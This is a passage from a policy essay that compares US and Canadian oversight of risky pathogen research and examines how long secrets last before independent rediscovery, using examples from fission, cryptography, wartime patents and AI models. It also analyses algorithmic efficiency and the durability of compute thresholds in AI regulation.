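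Microbiologists reply that the country needs much of this work to prepare for outbreaks. ASM (2026) warned that stopping research in the policy's broad categories would impede the response to infectious diseases. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP News that the government should invest in facilities and training to make the work safe. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asking what gap in existing safeguards another oversight committee would fill.

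Officials deny that the policy will have this effect. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the health department's preparedness office, says the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products and is not meant to impede basic or applied research. This partly answers the objection, since a company already developing a vaccine is probably safe. But the microbiologists are at least as worried about earlier research into how pathogens change, which companies may need to decide what vaccine to make. The tuberculosis suspensions show that such research can be halted, though they happened under the executive order and before the review body existed.

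The dispute over preparedness is hard to settle because neither side has a reliable estimate of both the risk and the benefit. The objection that the policy is vague is easier to check against the text, and it holds up well. ASM called the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written" and pointed out that the penalties are high, which gives a cautious university a reason to drop projects the government might have approved. Lipsitch's doubts carry particular weight because he wants stricter control. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), he said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall, who had been fairly optimistic in 2024, thought the new policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

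Guidance from the agencies could remove some of the ambiguity, for instance by giving worked examples of research that the definition does and doesn't cover. The policy gave the agencies until mid-November 2026 to write this guidance.

### Canada's licences

Canada regulates laboratories rather than research grants. Under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009, almost anyone who works with a human pathogen capable of causing disease needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, whoever funds the work. Working without one is an offence. The agency groups pathogens by risk, and people who handle the most sensitive ones also need a security clearance. Organisations applying for a research licence must submit a plan for managing the risks, including misuse of the results.

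The law therefore applies when a laboratory knows it has a certain pathogen, without anyone needing to predict a result. The organisation has to make predictions later, when it identifies risky projects under its own plan. Canada has no equivalent of the American ban on funding a whole category of experiments, so its system places fewer restrictions on research that merely sounds alarming. It also covers the private laboratories that American policy leaves out. The United States could cover them only by passing a law, since a funding agency has no authority over people who don't want its money.

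### The mousepox result

In 2001, Australian researchers reported that a mousepox virus they had altered killed mice that should have been resistant, including many that had been vaccinated. They had not been looking for this result. They were trying to develop a contraceptive to control mice, a serious farm pest in Australia. Mousepox does not infect people, but the finding caused alarm because related viruses do, including the one that causes smallpox.

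Most of the American definitions would not have covered this project. Mousepox was not among the 15 agents listed in 2012, and it was not a potential pandemic pathogen, so the 2017 framework would not have applied. The result fits two of the Fink report's types of experiment, since the modified virus was more virulent and made a vaccine less effective, and the Fink committee discussed the case. But a biosafety committee reading the original proposal would have seen a plan for pest control. Canada's Act deals with human pathogens, so it would not have covered the virus.

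The 2026 policy does better, at least on paper. Its definition includes research that "achieves" a listed outcome, intended or not, and it covers animal diseases. A federally funded scientist who got such a result today would have to stop at once if the work might meet the definition, and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Whether the work met the definition would depend on the second condition, its consequences for society. A virus confined to laboratory mice poses little danger to society, so the decision would probably depend on whether officials saw the finding as an information hazard.

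But by then, the scientist would already know the result. Halting the work could prevent further experiments and perhaps an accident, but the policy leaves publication largely to the terms of the grant and to journals, which "could consider" a stricter review.

Another weakness of the reporting rule is that a researcher can be penalised for failing to "recognize and report" an unanticipated result, so researchers must notice the significance of something they were not looking for. Some will report every oddity to be safe, while others may avoid the follow-up test that would show what they have found.

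Two other scientists in Canberra, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued later in 2001 that the mousepox result was foreseeable from earlier published work. If they were right, an outcome-based review might have caught the project, provided someone with their knowledge had read the proposal. The standard in the 2026 policy is what people with relevant expertise would generally expect, which is sensible. But the applicant and a committee at the applicant's own institution apply it first, and an expert in pest control may not know which immunologist to ask.

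### Danger that appears only in combination

Outcome-based rules apply to one project at a time, but some dangerous results come from combining several harmless projects. Between 1997 and 2005, a team led by the pathologist Jeffery Taubenberger used preserved tissue to work out the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. The team published the sequence in stages. Other laboratories had developed methods for studying ordinary influenza viruses. In 2005, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the sequence and these methods to recreate the 1918 virus.

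Recreating an extinct virus is the seventh outcome on the 2026 list, so the last project would need review today and might well be banned. The earlier projects probably would not need review, because reading a sequence from dead tissue does not make any agent more harmful. To object in 1997, a reviewer would have had to foresee what other people could do with the sequence eight years later. Most of the information had already been published by the time anyone could reasonably expect the dangerous outcome.

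The 2026 policy has one provision for this problem. Scientists whose projects have been through the independent review must stop and report if "the research or context changes" in a way that raises the risk, so a discovery in another laboratory could oblige them to halt. But this works only while the project is running. Once the grant has ended and the papers are out, there is no work to halt, and no official is responsible for reassessing what an old result now makes possible. The White House's monitoring group could watch for such combinations where biology meets AI, which may be where they next appear, but the policy does not require it to look anywhere else.

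## How long secrecy lasts before others find the same result

A state or company that keeps a result secret can't stop others from finding it independently. *Rediscovery time* is the interval between a secret result and its first independent discovery. It limits the delay that secrecy can provide, because once a second group has the result, the first no longer controls who gets it. The delay is shorter if a spy or departing employee passes the result on before then. Any work that relies on the delay must be finished before it ends. Replacing vulnerable encryption takes years, for example, but outsiders took two months to match circuits that Google had kept secret.

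Rediscovery time depends heavily on how many groups are looking. Suppose each group working on the problem has a 25% chance of finding the result each year. With one group, the secret has a 75% chance of lasting a year. With four independent groups, the chance is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, the same as the chance of lasting four years with one group.

The time between a secret discovery and its independent rediscovery is hard to measure. Outsiders seldom hear of secrets that held, so most known cases are ones that somebody else found or the owner later revealed. If the second finder also keeps quiet, the public record makes the interval look too long. A leak can be mistaken for an independent discovery, because people who picked up a hint may not admit it or even remember it. Announcing a result without the method, as Google did, also speeds up imitation.

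The table compares six results whose dates are at least partly public.

| Result | Found first | Found again | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting uranium atoms releases neutrons | Columbia University, by mid-March 1939 | A Paris group, which published in mid-March 1939 | Days at most |
| Pure carbon absorbs very few neutrons | Columbia University, April 1940 | No German measurement during the war | At least 5 years |
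| Public-key cryptography is possible | British intelligence, January 1970 | American academics, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A practical public-key system | British intelligence, November 1973 | American academics, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers | IBM, by 1974 | Academics, who worked on it from 1988 and published in 1990 | 14 to 16 years |
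| A reasoning model, a type of AI model | OpenAI, which released a preview in September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 4 months from the release |

### Fission, 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began arguing for nuclear secrecy in the mid-1930s, before anyone had discovered fission. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his campaign. In February 1939, shortly after news of fission reached New York, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He warned that if fission released neutrons, they might split more atoms in a chain reaction and make a bomb possible, so physicists might have to stop publishing. By mid-March, Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia had detected the neutrons, but Joliot's group had also detected them and had already published its paper.

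Szilard then tried to keep the next result secret: the number of neutrons that each fission releases. He and his friends proposed that physicists still submit papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a competing American group agreed, but Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. A mistaken news report had also suggested that Americans had already published the important finding. On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate of the number of neutrons, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

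French silence might not have gained much time. The next major idea was that a reactor would work with a suitable *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all reached this idea between June 1939 and February 1940, although nobody had published it.

American physicists held back papers in 1940. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and the low figure meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as a moderator. Fermi thought it absurd to withhold the number, but he did so at the request of a senior colleague at Columbia. German scientists measured a much higher figure and gave up on carbon. Weart thinks publication of the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist takes a similar view.

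Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) disagree. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, they argue that the Germans chose sensibly given the materials they had. The best German graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, than any the Americans considered using. American companies had found an exceptionally pure raw material, while Germany had lost its American imports in January 1940 and was short of coke even for making steel. The Germans also knew more than the usual story suggests. Werner Heisenberg had predicted roughly the right value for pure carbon in 1939, and the physicist Wilhelm Hanle found the boron in 1941. In its February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged the impurity but concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Park and colleagues argue that even Fermi's figure was probably close to the truth by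 accident.

So withholding one number probably did not decide the outcome. If it had been published, German scientists could still have learned that their samples were the problem about a year before Hanle worked it out. They might then have searched harder for better graphite, but they would also have needed a supply of it.

Secrecy also kept the result from allies. Weart notes that the British followed French refugees in preferring heavy water and considered carbon an unlikely choice.

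The physicists' silence was incomplete, too. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting that reactors could produce a new element, later named plutonium, suitable for chain reactions. Szilard persuaded him to delay it. A few weeks later two Berkeley scientists published the discovery of neptunium, the first step in that process, because they had not seen its connection with fission. The protests that followed helped the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review all American papers on the subject.

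### Two secrets in cryptography

In the 1960s James Ellis, who worked for the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, believed like everyone else that two people could not exchange secret messages unless they already shared a key. An old Bell Telephone report on protecting phone calls changed his mind. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he then took only a few minutes one night to prove that, in theory, they could do so without a shared key. He wrote up the proof for colleagues in January 1970. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks devised a practical method, essentially the RSA system, which is still one of the best-known forms of public-key cryptography.

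Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published RSA ten months later. Researchers working in the open therefore got from the idea to a working method in less than a year, while GCHQ had taken nearly four. The most likely reason is that many more people could work on the problem once they knew about it.

The evidence suggests that Diffie and Hellman made their discovery independently, though a leak is always hard to rule out. According to a US Department of Defense profile of Diffie, neither man knew of the British work, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention.

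GCHQ did not make its work public until 1997, according to the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* (2021). If GCHQ had stayed silent, historians could not have measured how long its secret lasted before others found the same result. Ellis explains that cryptographers' secrets normally come out only when further secrecy clearly has no benefit. The public record therefore contains mostly secrets that had already lost their value, and some secrets that lasted longer may still be hidden.

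Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature much longer. It attacks a cipher by comparing how the cipher encrypts pairs of related messages. IBM's designers knew of it by 1974 and built DES, which became the American encryption standard in 1977, to resist it. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of those designers, explains why they kept the technique secret. It worked against many ciphers, and after discussions with the NSA they decided that revealing it would weaken the American lead in cryptography. The Senate Intelligence Committee recorded IBM's statement that the NSA had asked the company not to discuss sensitive information from tests of its algorithms.

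Academics began to find parts of the technique in 1988. Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. The interval was probably long in part because the field was small in the 1970s. The strength of DES may also have delayed rediscovery, since DES was the most prominent cipher and outsiders who tried similar ideas on it would have had little success.

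IBM and the NSA were hiding the reason for DES's strength, but their secrecy led many people to suspect a deliberate weakness. It also left designers elsewhere without warning of this kind of attack. Both the 1988 work and Murphy's paper described attacks on versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT.

### Wartime patents

The best large body of evidence on how long secrecy usually lasts comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications kept secret, about one in every 25 filed. They covered radar, cryptography, synthetic materials and other fields.

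In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), Gross used the programme's sudden end to study its effects. The government cancelled nearly all the remaining secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. Gross measured how secret patents differed from open ones of the same type and filing year, then checked whether the difference changed with the length of secrecy. He left out patents from the atomic bomb project, which stayed secret longer.

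To test whether the inventions stayed secret, Gross traced new technical words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Words from secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books only after the orders ended in 1945. That suggests the programme kept most of the inventions out of public view for up to five years.

It is weaker evidence about rediscovery. A second inventor might have used different words, received a secrecy order too, or worked for the enemy. Officials could lift an order if they learned that the enemy had similar technology, but they tended to "play it safe" and leave orders in place, so the small number of early releases doesn't show that rediscovery was rare.

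The secrecy programme's harms are clearer. Among inventors outside the government's main wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which had been secret for longer. The difference came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, with no sign that people permanently forgot the original ones. Companies that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, at least until 1960. The effect was strongest for small companies and those without government research contracts. Almost no terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, compared with about 10% of other new chemical terms.

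### How quickly competitors match AI models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but withheld the details. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, which anyone could download, and published a paper on how it had trained R1.

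The full version of o1 came out in December 2024. The research group Epoch AI gives it 142.7 on an index that combines many tests of ability. An updated R1 from May 2025 scores 142.2 in Epoch AI's later data, so an open model nearly matched o1 in a little over five months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed o1 at the end of March.

These intervals start from the date OpenAI released its models. Its researchers had the method earlier, so the true rediscovery time is longer, though outsiders don't know by how much. The release also showed competitors what to aim for, and they might have taken much longer if OpenAI had never mentioned the method.

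Broader comparisons give gaps of several months:

- From January to May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, Epoch AI estimates. A stricter way of judging when an open model has caught up gives six months. The average from 2023 to October 2025 was three months.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for.
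- Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

Private test results are probably the better guide to the gap. Even they may understate it, because leading companies do not release all their strongest models.

Leads at the top are shorter. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, but the median leader has held the top spot for about seven weeks. These short leads mostly show how closely matched the top companies are, since a company can take the lead by building a larger model, without finding a new method.

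All these figures measure what models can do, and a competitor can close a gap in ability in several ways:

- *Reproduction* means working out a method from public hints and the competitor's own experiments. Secrecy can slow this only by hiding the hints.
- *Staff movement* brings know-how from one company to another, including knowledge of what failed.
- *Leaks and theft* transfer the method itself. Better security can reduce them.
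- *Distillation* means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It can copy abilities without revealing how the developer produced them, and it requires access to the stronger model.

A four-month gap could therefore mean that a competitor reproduced the method in weeks and spent the rest of the time getting enough chips, or that it never reproduced the method and relied on distillation. R1 is better evidence of reproduction than most models, because DeepSeek published a training method that others could try. But outsiders cannot tell how closely that method resembles OpenAI's, or how much DeepSeek learned from other companies' models.

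### When AI does the searching

AI may shorten rediscovery times by making it cheap to add searchers. In the earlier example, going from one group to four cut a secret's chance of lasting a year from 75% to 32%, and a laboratory can run thousands of AI agents. But the arithmetic assumes the searchers are independent. Copies of one model are likely to try similar ideas, so each extra copy probably adds less than an extra research group would. For the same reason, two companies with similar models may find the same thing at nearly the same time.

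The most suggestive evidence comes from cryptography. The weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI found separately in 2026 may overlap, but the companies are withholding the dates, so outsiders cannot calculate how far apart the discoveries were. The contestants who used AI agents to beat Google's hidden circuits knew that better circuits existed and had a score to aim for, so their search was much easier than a search for an unannounced result.

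This is too little evidence to estimate how much AI shortens the interval. If models come to do most of the searching, a company's secret may last only until a competitor has an equally good model, which on current figures means months. AI will probably shorten the interval less for results that depend on slow physical experiments or scarce materials.

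## Algorithmic efficiency in AI and the limits set on computing power

Secrecy about AI training methods may last only months, so regulators cannot rely on it for long. Laws on the most capable models depend instead on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated if researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

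### Why the rules count computing power

A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Training also needs physical chips, which officials can count. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett points out that a handful of suppliers make the memory and the chip-making machines behind AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. The largest known one, in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Researchers often use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit of computing power.

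Compute has also been a reasonable guide to what a model can do, because developers with more of it can train larger models on more data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, and that some of these runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act has two thresholds for training compute (*Global AI Regulation Corpus*, 2026). At 10²³ FLOP, regulators presume that a model is general-purpose. At 10²⁵ FLOP, stricter duties apply because the model may pose a "systemic risk", and officials can also apply these duties to a model below this threshold because of its capabilities. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

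California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a risk management plan and report on their models, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. New York adopted most of the same provisions. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) predicted that only a few companies would meet the thresholds. Illinois has since passed its own law. None of the three state laws bans training above a threshold, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as rules on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

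California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP already misses some leading models. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less compute than that to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had escaped regulation because the rules relied on that threshold alone. In 2025 OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5 by concentrating on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

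In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models might still have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

The disclosure weakens the legal threshold more than it weakens chips as a control point. Using 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 12,000 H100s running at full speed, and 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1,200. Officials can find a data centre of either size. Chips stop being a control point only when a dangerous model requires so few that officials can't find them. How soon that happens depends on how fast efficiency improves.

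### How researchers measure efficiency

*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches the same level with a tenth of the compute, efficiency has increased tenfold.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early measurement from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular models in 2020 and found that matching AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, by then took 44 times less compute. Such measurements depend on the performance target. Progress looks slow if the target is easy, because old methods can reach it with a little more compute. Old methods may be almost unable to reach a hard target at any scale, in which case better algorithms seem to explain nearly all the improvement.

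One of the two main ways researchers measure algorithmic progress in language models is to choose a test score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through those models. The slope gives the rate of progress.

The other approach fits an equation to many models at once, such as:

ability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much ability rises with compute, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by *d* in a year, a developer can reach the same ability with e^(*d*/*k*) times less compute. A small error in *k* can therefore change the estimated gain a lot. If *d*/*k* is 1.8, the yearly gain is about sixfold, but if the true *k* is a third smaller, the gain is about fifteenfold.

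### From 3 to 60 times a year

The most quoted estimate, a threefold fall in required compute each year, comes from a 2024 analysis of language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, but not *post-training*, in which developers teach the model to reason, write code and follow instructions. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the analysis, gives the estimate's plausible range as 1.5- to 64-fold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the fall was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

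Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. Their main estimate was that the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability falls sixfold each year. The estimate ranged from twofold to fiftyfold, depending on which family of models they used to work out how ability rises with computing power.

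The highest estimate comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher fitted trend lines to models released from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach each of a series of ability levels was falling. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. That average depends heavily on one ability level, at which required compute seemed to fall nearly 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the average is about 25-fold. Scher's overall guess, taking other studies into account, was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

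A commenter objected that developers may have tuned newer models to the tests, and that reasoning models make up for less training compute by using more each time they answer. But Scher's and the commenter's predictions about one DeepSeek model were closer than these objections suggest. Scher expected developers to match it a year later with 20 times less compute, and the commenter expected about 13 times less.

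Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher measures *catch-up*, or how little compute others need to repeat what somebody has already done. Followers know that the result is possible, and they can distil a stronger model. Other researchers want to know how much more the leading developer could achieve with the same compute by using better methods. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because the smaller model's compute total doesn't include the compute used for the stronger one. Catch-up is the more relevant measure for a compute threshold, because a copy of a dangerous model is dangerous even if it took little compute to make.

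The data are also poor, because most leading companies keep their training compute secret and hardly any figures exist for post-training. In the Epoch AI article, Ho's best guess is that the compute required across all of training falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The evidence is too weak to support a particular number, but nearly every study finds that required compute falls several-fold each year.

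### How long a threshold lasts

If the compute a model requires falls by a factor of *g* each year, it takes ln *F* / ln *g* years to fall by a factor of *F*. A tenfold fall, such as from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, takes 2.1 years if *g* is 3 and about 7 months if *g* is 60.

The same formula can be used to estimate roughly when a small group could train today's large models. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counts an H100 as performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen H100s at full speed would perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. They could train a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today in that time if the compute needed fell 200-fold.

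| Yearly fall in required compute | Where the rate comes from | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a 200-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | The 2024 analysis of pretraining | 2.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 3.0 years |
| 10-fold | Best guess in the Epoch AI article | 1 year | 2.3 years |
| 20-fold | Overall guess by Scher | 9 months | 21 months |
| 60-fold | Highest estimate by Scher | 7 months | 16 months |

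Chips never run at full speed for a whole year. At 40% of full speed, the sixteen H100s could train the model only after the computing it needs had fallen 500-fold, which takes 5.7 years at the threefold rate. But Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continues, a group with the budget for sixteen H100s would gain by a factor of about 4.5 a year (3 × 1.49) and could train the model after 3.5 years, assuming its chips ran at full speed.

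### Gains that depend on scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this is often wrong. They trained small language models with and without the improvements that had become standard since 2017, and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same performance. All the changes they tested, including the move from an older design, gave a combined 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

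They then compared two designs at different scales. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the basis of most current language models, and the LSTM is the design it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, which took both designs more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute of notable models in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. It has three parts:

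- The switch from LSTMs to Transformers gave a gain of 352-fold.
- A better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data gave 3.7-fold.
- Everything else they counted gave 2.6-fold.

The gains from the first two changes depend on the scale of training, and together they account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic efficiency might have improved 20-fold over the whole period, less than hardware did.

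This makes it much harder to predict how long a 200-fold fall would take. Methods that save a lot of compute at 10²⁶ FLOP may save little at 10²³, so required compute could fall quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches what sixteen chips can do. At 2.1-fold a year, the 200-fold fall would take about seven years instead of 4.8. But most of the past gain came from two changes, so an average rate is a poor guide to when the next one will arrive. A new design could bring a large fall suddenly, or nothing comparable might happen for a decade.

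Ho replied to an earlier version of the paper in the February 2026 article for Epoch AI. Ho thought the paper supported the idea that scale explains much of the measured progress, but objected that it extrapolated from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³ FLOP, a range over which the advantage itself might change. The experiments also did not test better training data or post-training. Ho thinks better data explain a large share of recent progress, since models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

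If Ho is right about data, 4.8 years could also be too long. Distillation produced DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and needed about 3% of the compute. A small group could save compute this way, but distillation alone would not let the group surpass the stronger model, so the savings help groups that are catching up more than those developing new capabilities.

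### Would limits on compute slow the research?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap on compute might slow the improvements that undermine it. Barnett tested this idea on 36 pretraining innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated from the original paper how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. About half needed less computing power than eight top-end chips provide. A cap on total operations at the amount used to train the 2019 model GPT-2 would also have allowed about half. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways to do the same calculation.

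These figures understate the compute the research used, because they leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of proving that a method works at scale. But researchers under a cap would waste less compute and look for methods that need little of it to test. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

Caps on compute may matter more in future. The compute used to develop new innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If that growth continued, the median innovation of 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow research.

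Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to have a larger effect, and warn that these limits may "substantially slow" algorithmic progress. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Barnett counts each innovation once, while Gundlach and colleagues find that a very small number produced most of the gain. The Transformer shows how both can be right. Its inventors needed just one machine with eight chips, so even a strict cap would hardly have stopped them. But its largest savings appear only at scale, so under a cap other researchers might have been slow to notice them and could not have fully used them. A cap could therefore delay the benefits of a method without preventing its discovery, and the published method would be available to anyone who later got more chips.

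### Who gains from efficiency

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of greater compute efficiency. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The *performance effect* is that everyone, including the largest developers, can train a better model with the compute they already have. The largest developers therefore tend to reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead even as older capabilities spread.

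This gives governments some warning, because they can learn about a dangerous ability from the largest developers, whom they can identify, before smaller groups have it. They can use the interval to prepare defences. If gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the interval may be longer, because large developers benefit most. But the large developers' lead helps only if stronger models can defend against weaker ones. Stronger models may be able to do this for software, by finding and fixing flaws. They are less likely to protect against a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because vaccines take time to develop and distribute however good the defender's model is.

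Efficiency also has large benefits, because cheaper AI helps almost everyone who uses it and lets universities and small companies train models that only the largest firms could once afford, including for safety research. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, found that the price of reaching a given score on a test fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributed a factor of about 3 to better algorithms. Despite these savings, the cost of the leading developers' largest training runs is rising about 3.5-fold a year.

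### Revising or replacing the thresholds

Governments can lower a threshold as efficiency improves. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds for this reason, and it can already cover a smaller model that officials consider risky. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that American rules for large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP. IT之家 reports that Anthropic expects the proposal to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, although a large company can also bear regulation more easily than a small one.

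David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made that objection to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports him saying that the threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and was about 100 times below the leading models. McCandlish's statement four days later weakened the claim about leading models, because it showed that some were much closer to 10²⁵ than Sacks had assumed. The concern about small developers remains, though a law can exempt them with a revenue test like California's. That test would also exempt a small company with an unusually efficient and dangerous model.

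Because training runs keep growing, a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year, including some that are no longer remarkable. It also misses efficient models with abilities that once required far more compute. The law article *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that definitions based on FLOP may not last for this reason, and lists other measures lawmakers could use, such as test scores, revenue and number of users.

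In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would wait to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is a closer measure of ability than compute, and it accounts for better pretraining methods, which lower the loss even if compute stays the same. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss was an excellent research tool but had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not reflect post-training, which provides much of a model's usefulness.

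Tests of a finished model's abilities avoid that problem, but they come too late to prevent a dangerous model from being created. Barnett adds that existing tests often miss important abilities. Officials can therefore still use compute to decide which models to examine before and during training, and then use tests to decide what to do next.

How precise a threshold must be depends on its purpose. A disclosure law works reasonably well if it covers most of the leading developers, and lawmakers can correct it later. A ban on training dangerous models needs a threshold low enough that every such model exceeds it, since any model below it could be trained legally. Besides using better algorithms, developers might get around the threshold by spreading a training run across many small groups of chips, each of them legal, or by making a weaker model more capable by letting it run for longer on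 each task.

Governments could respond by monitoring smaller groups of chips, but each reduction would increase the number of owners they had to watch. As with the old limits on encryption keys, revising the threshold would eventually stop helping. In Barnett's example of a dangerous model trained on one consumer chip, it would already have stopped helping. Barnett also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

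## Proposals to restrict research on AI algorithms

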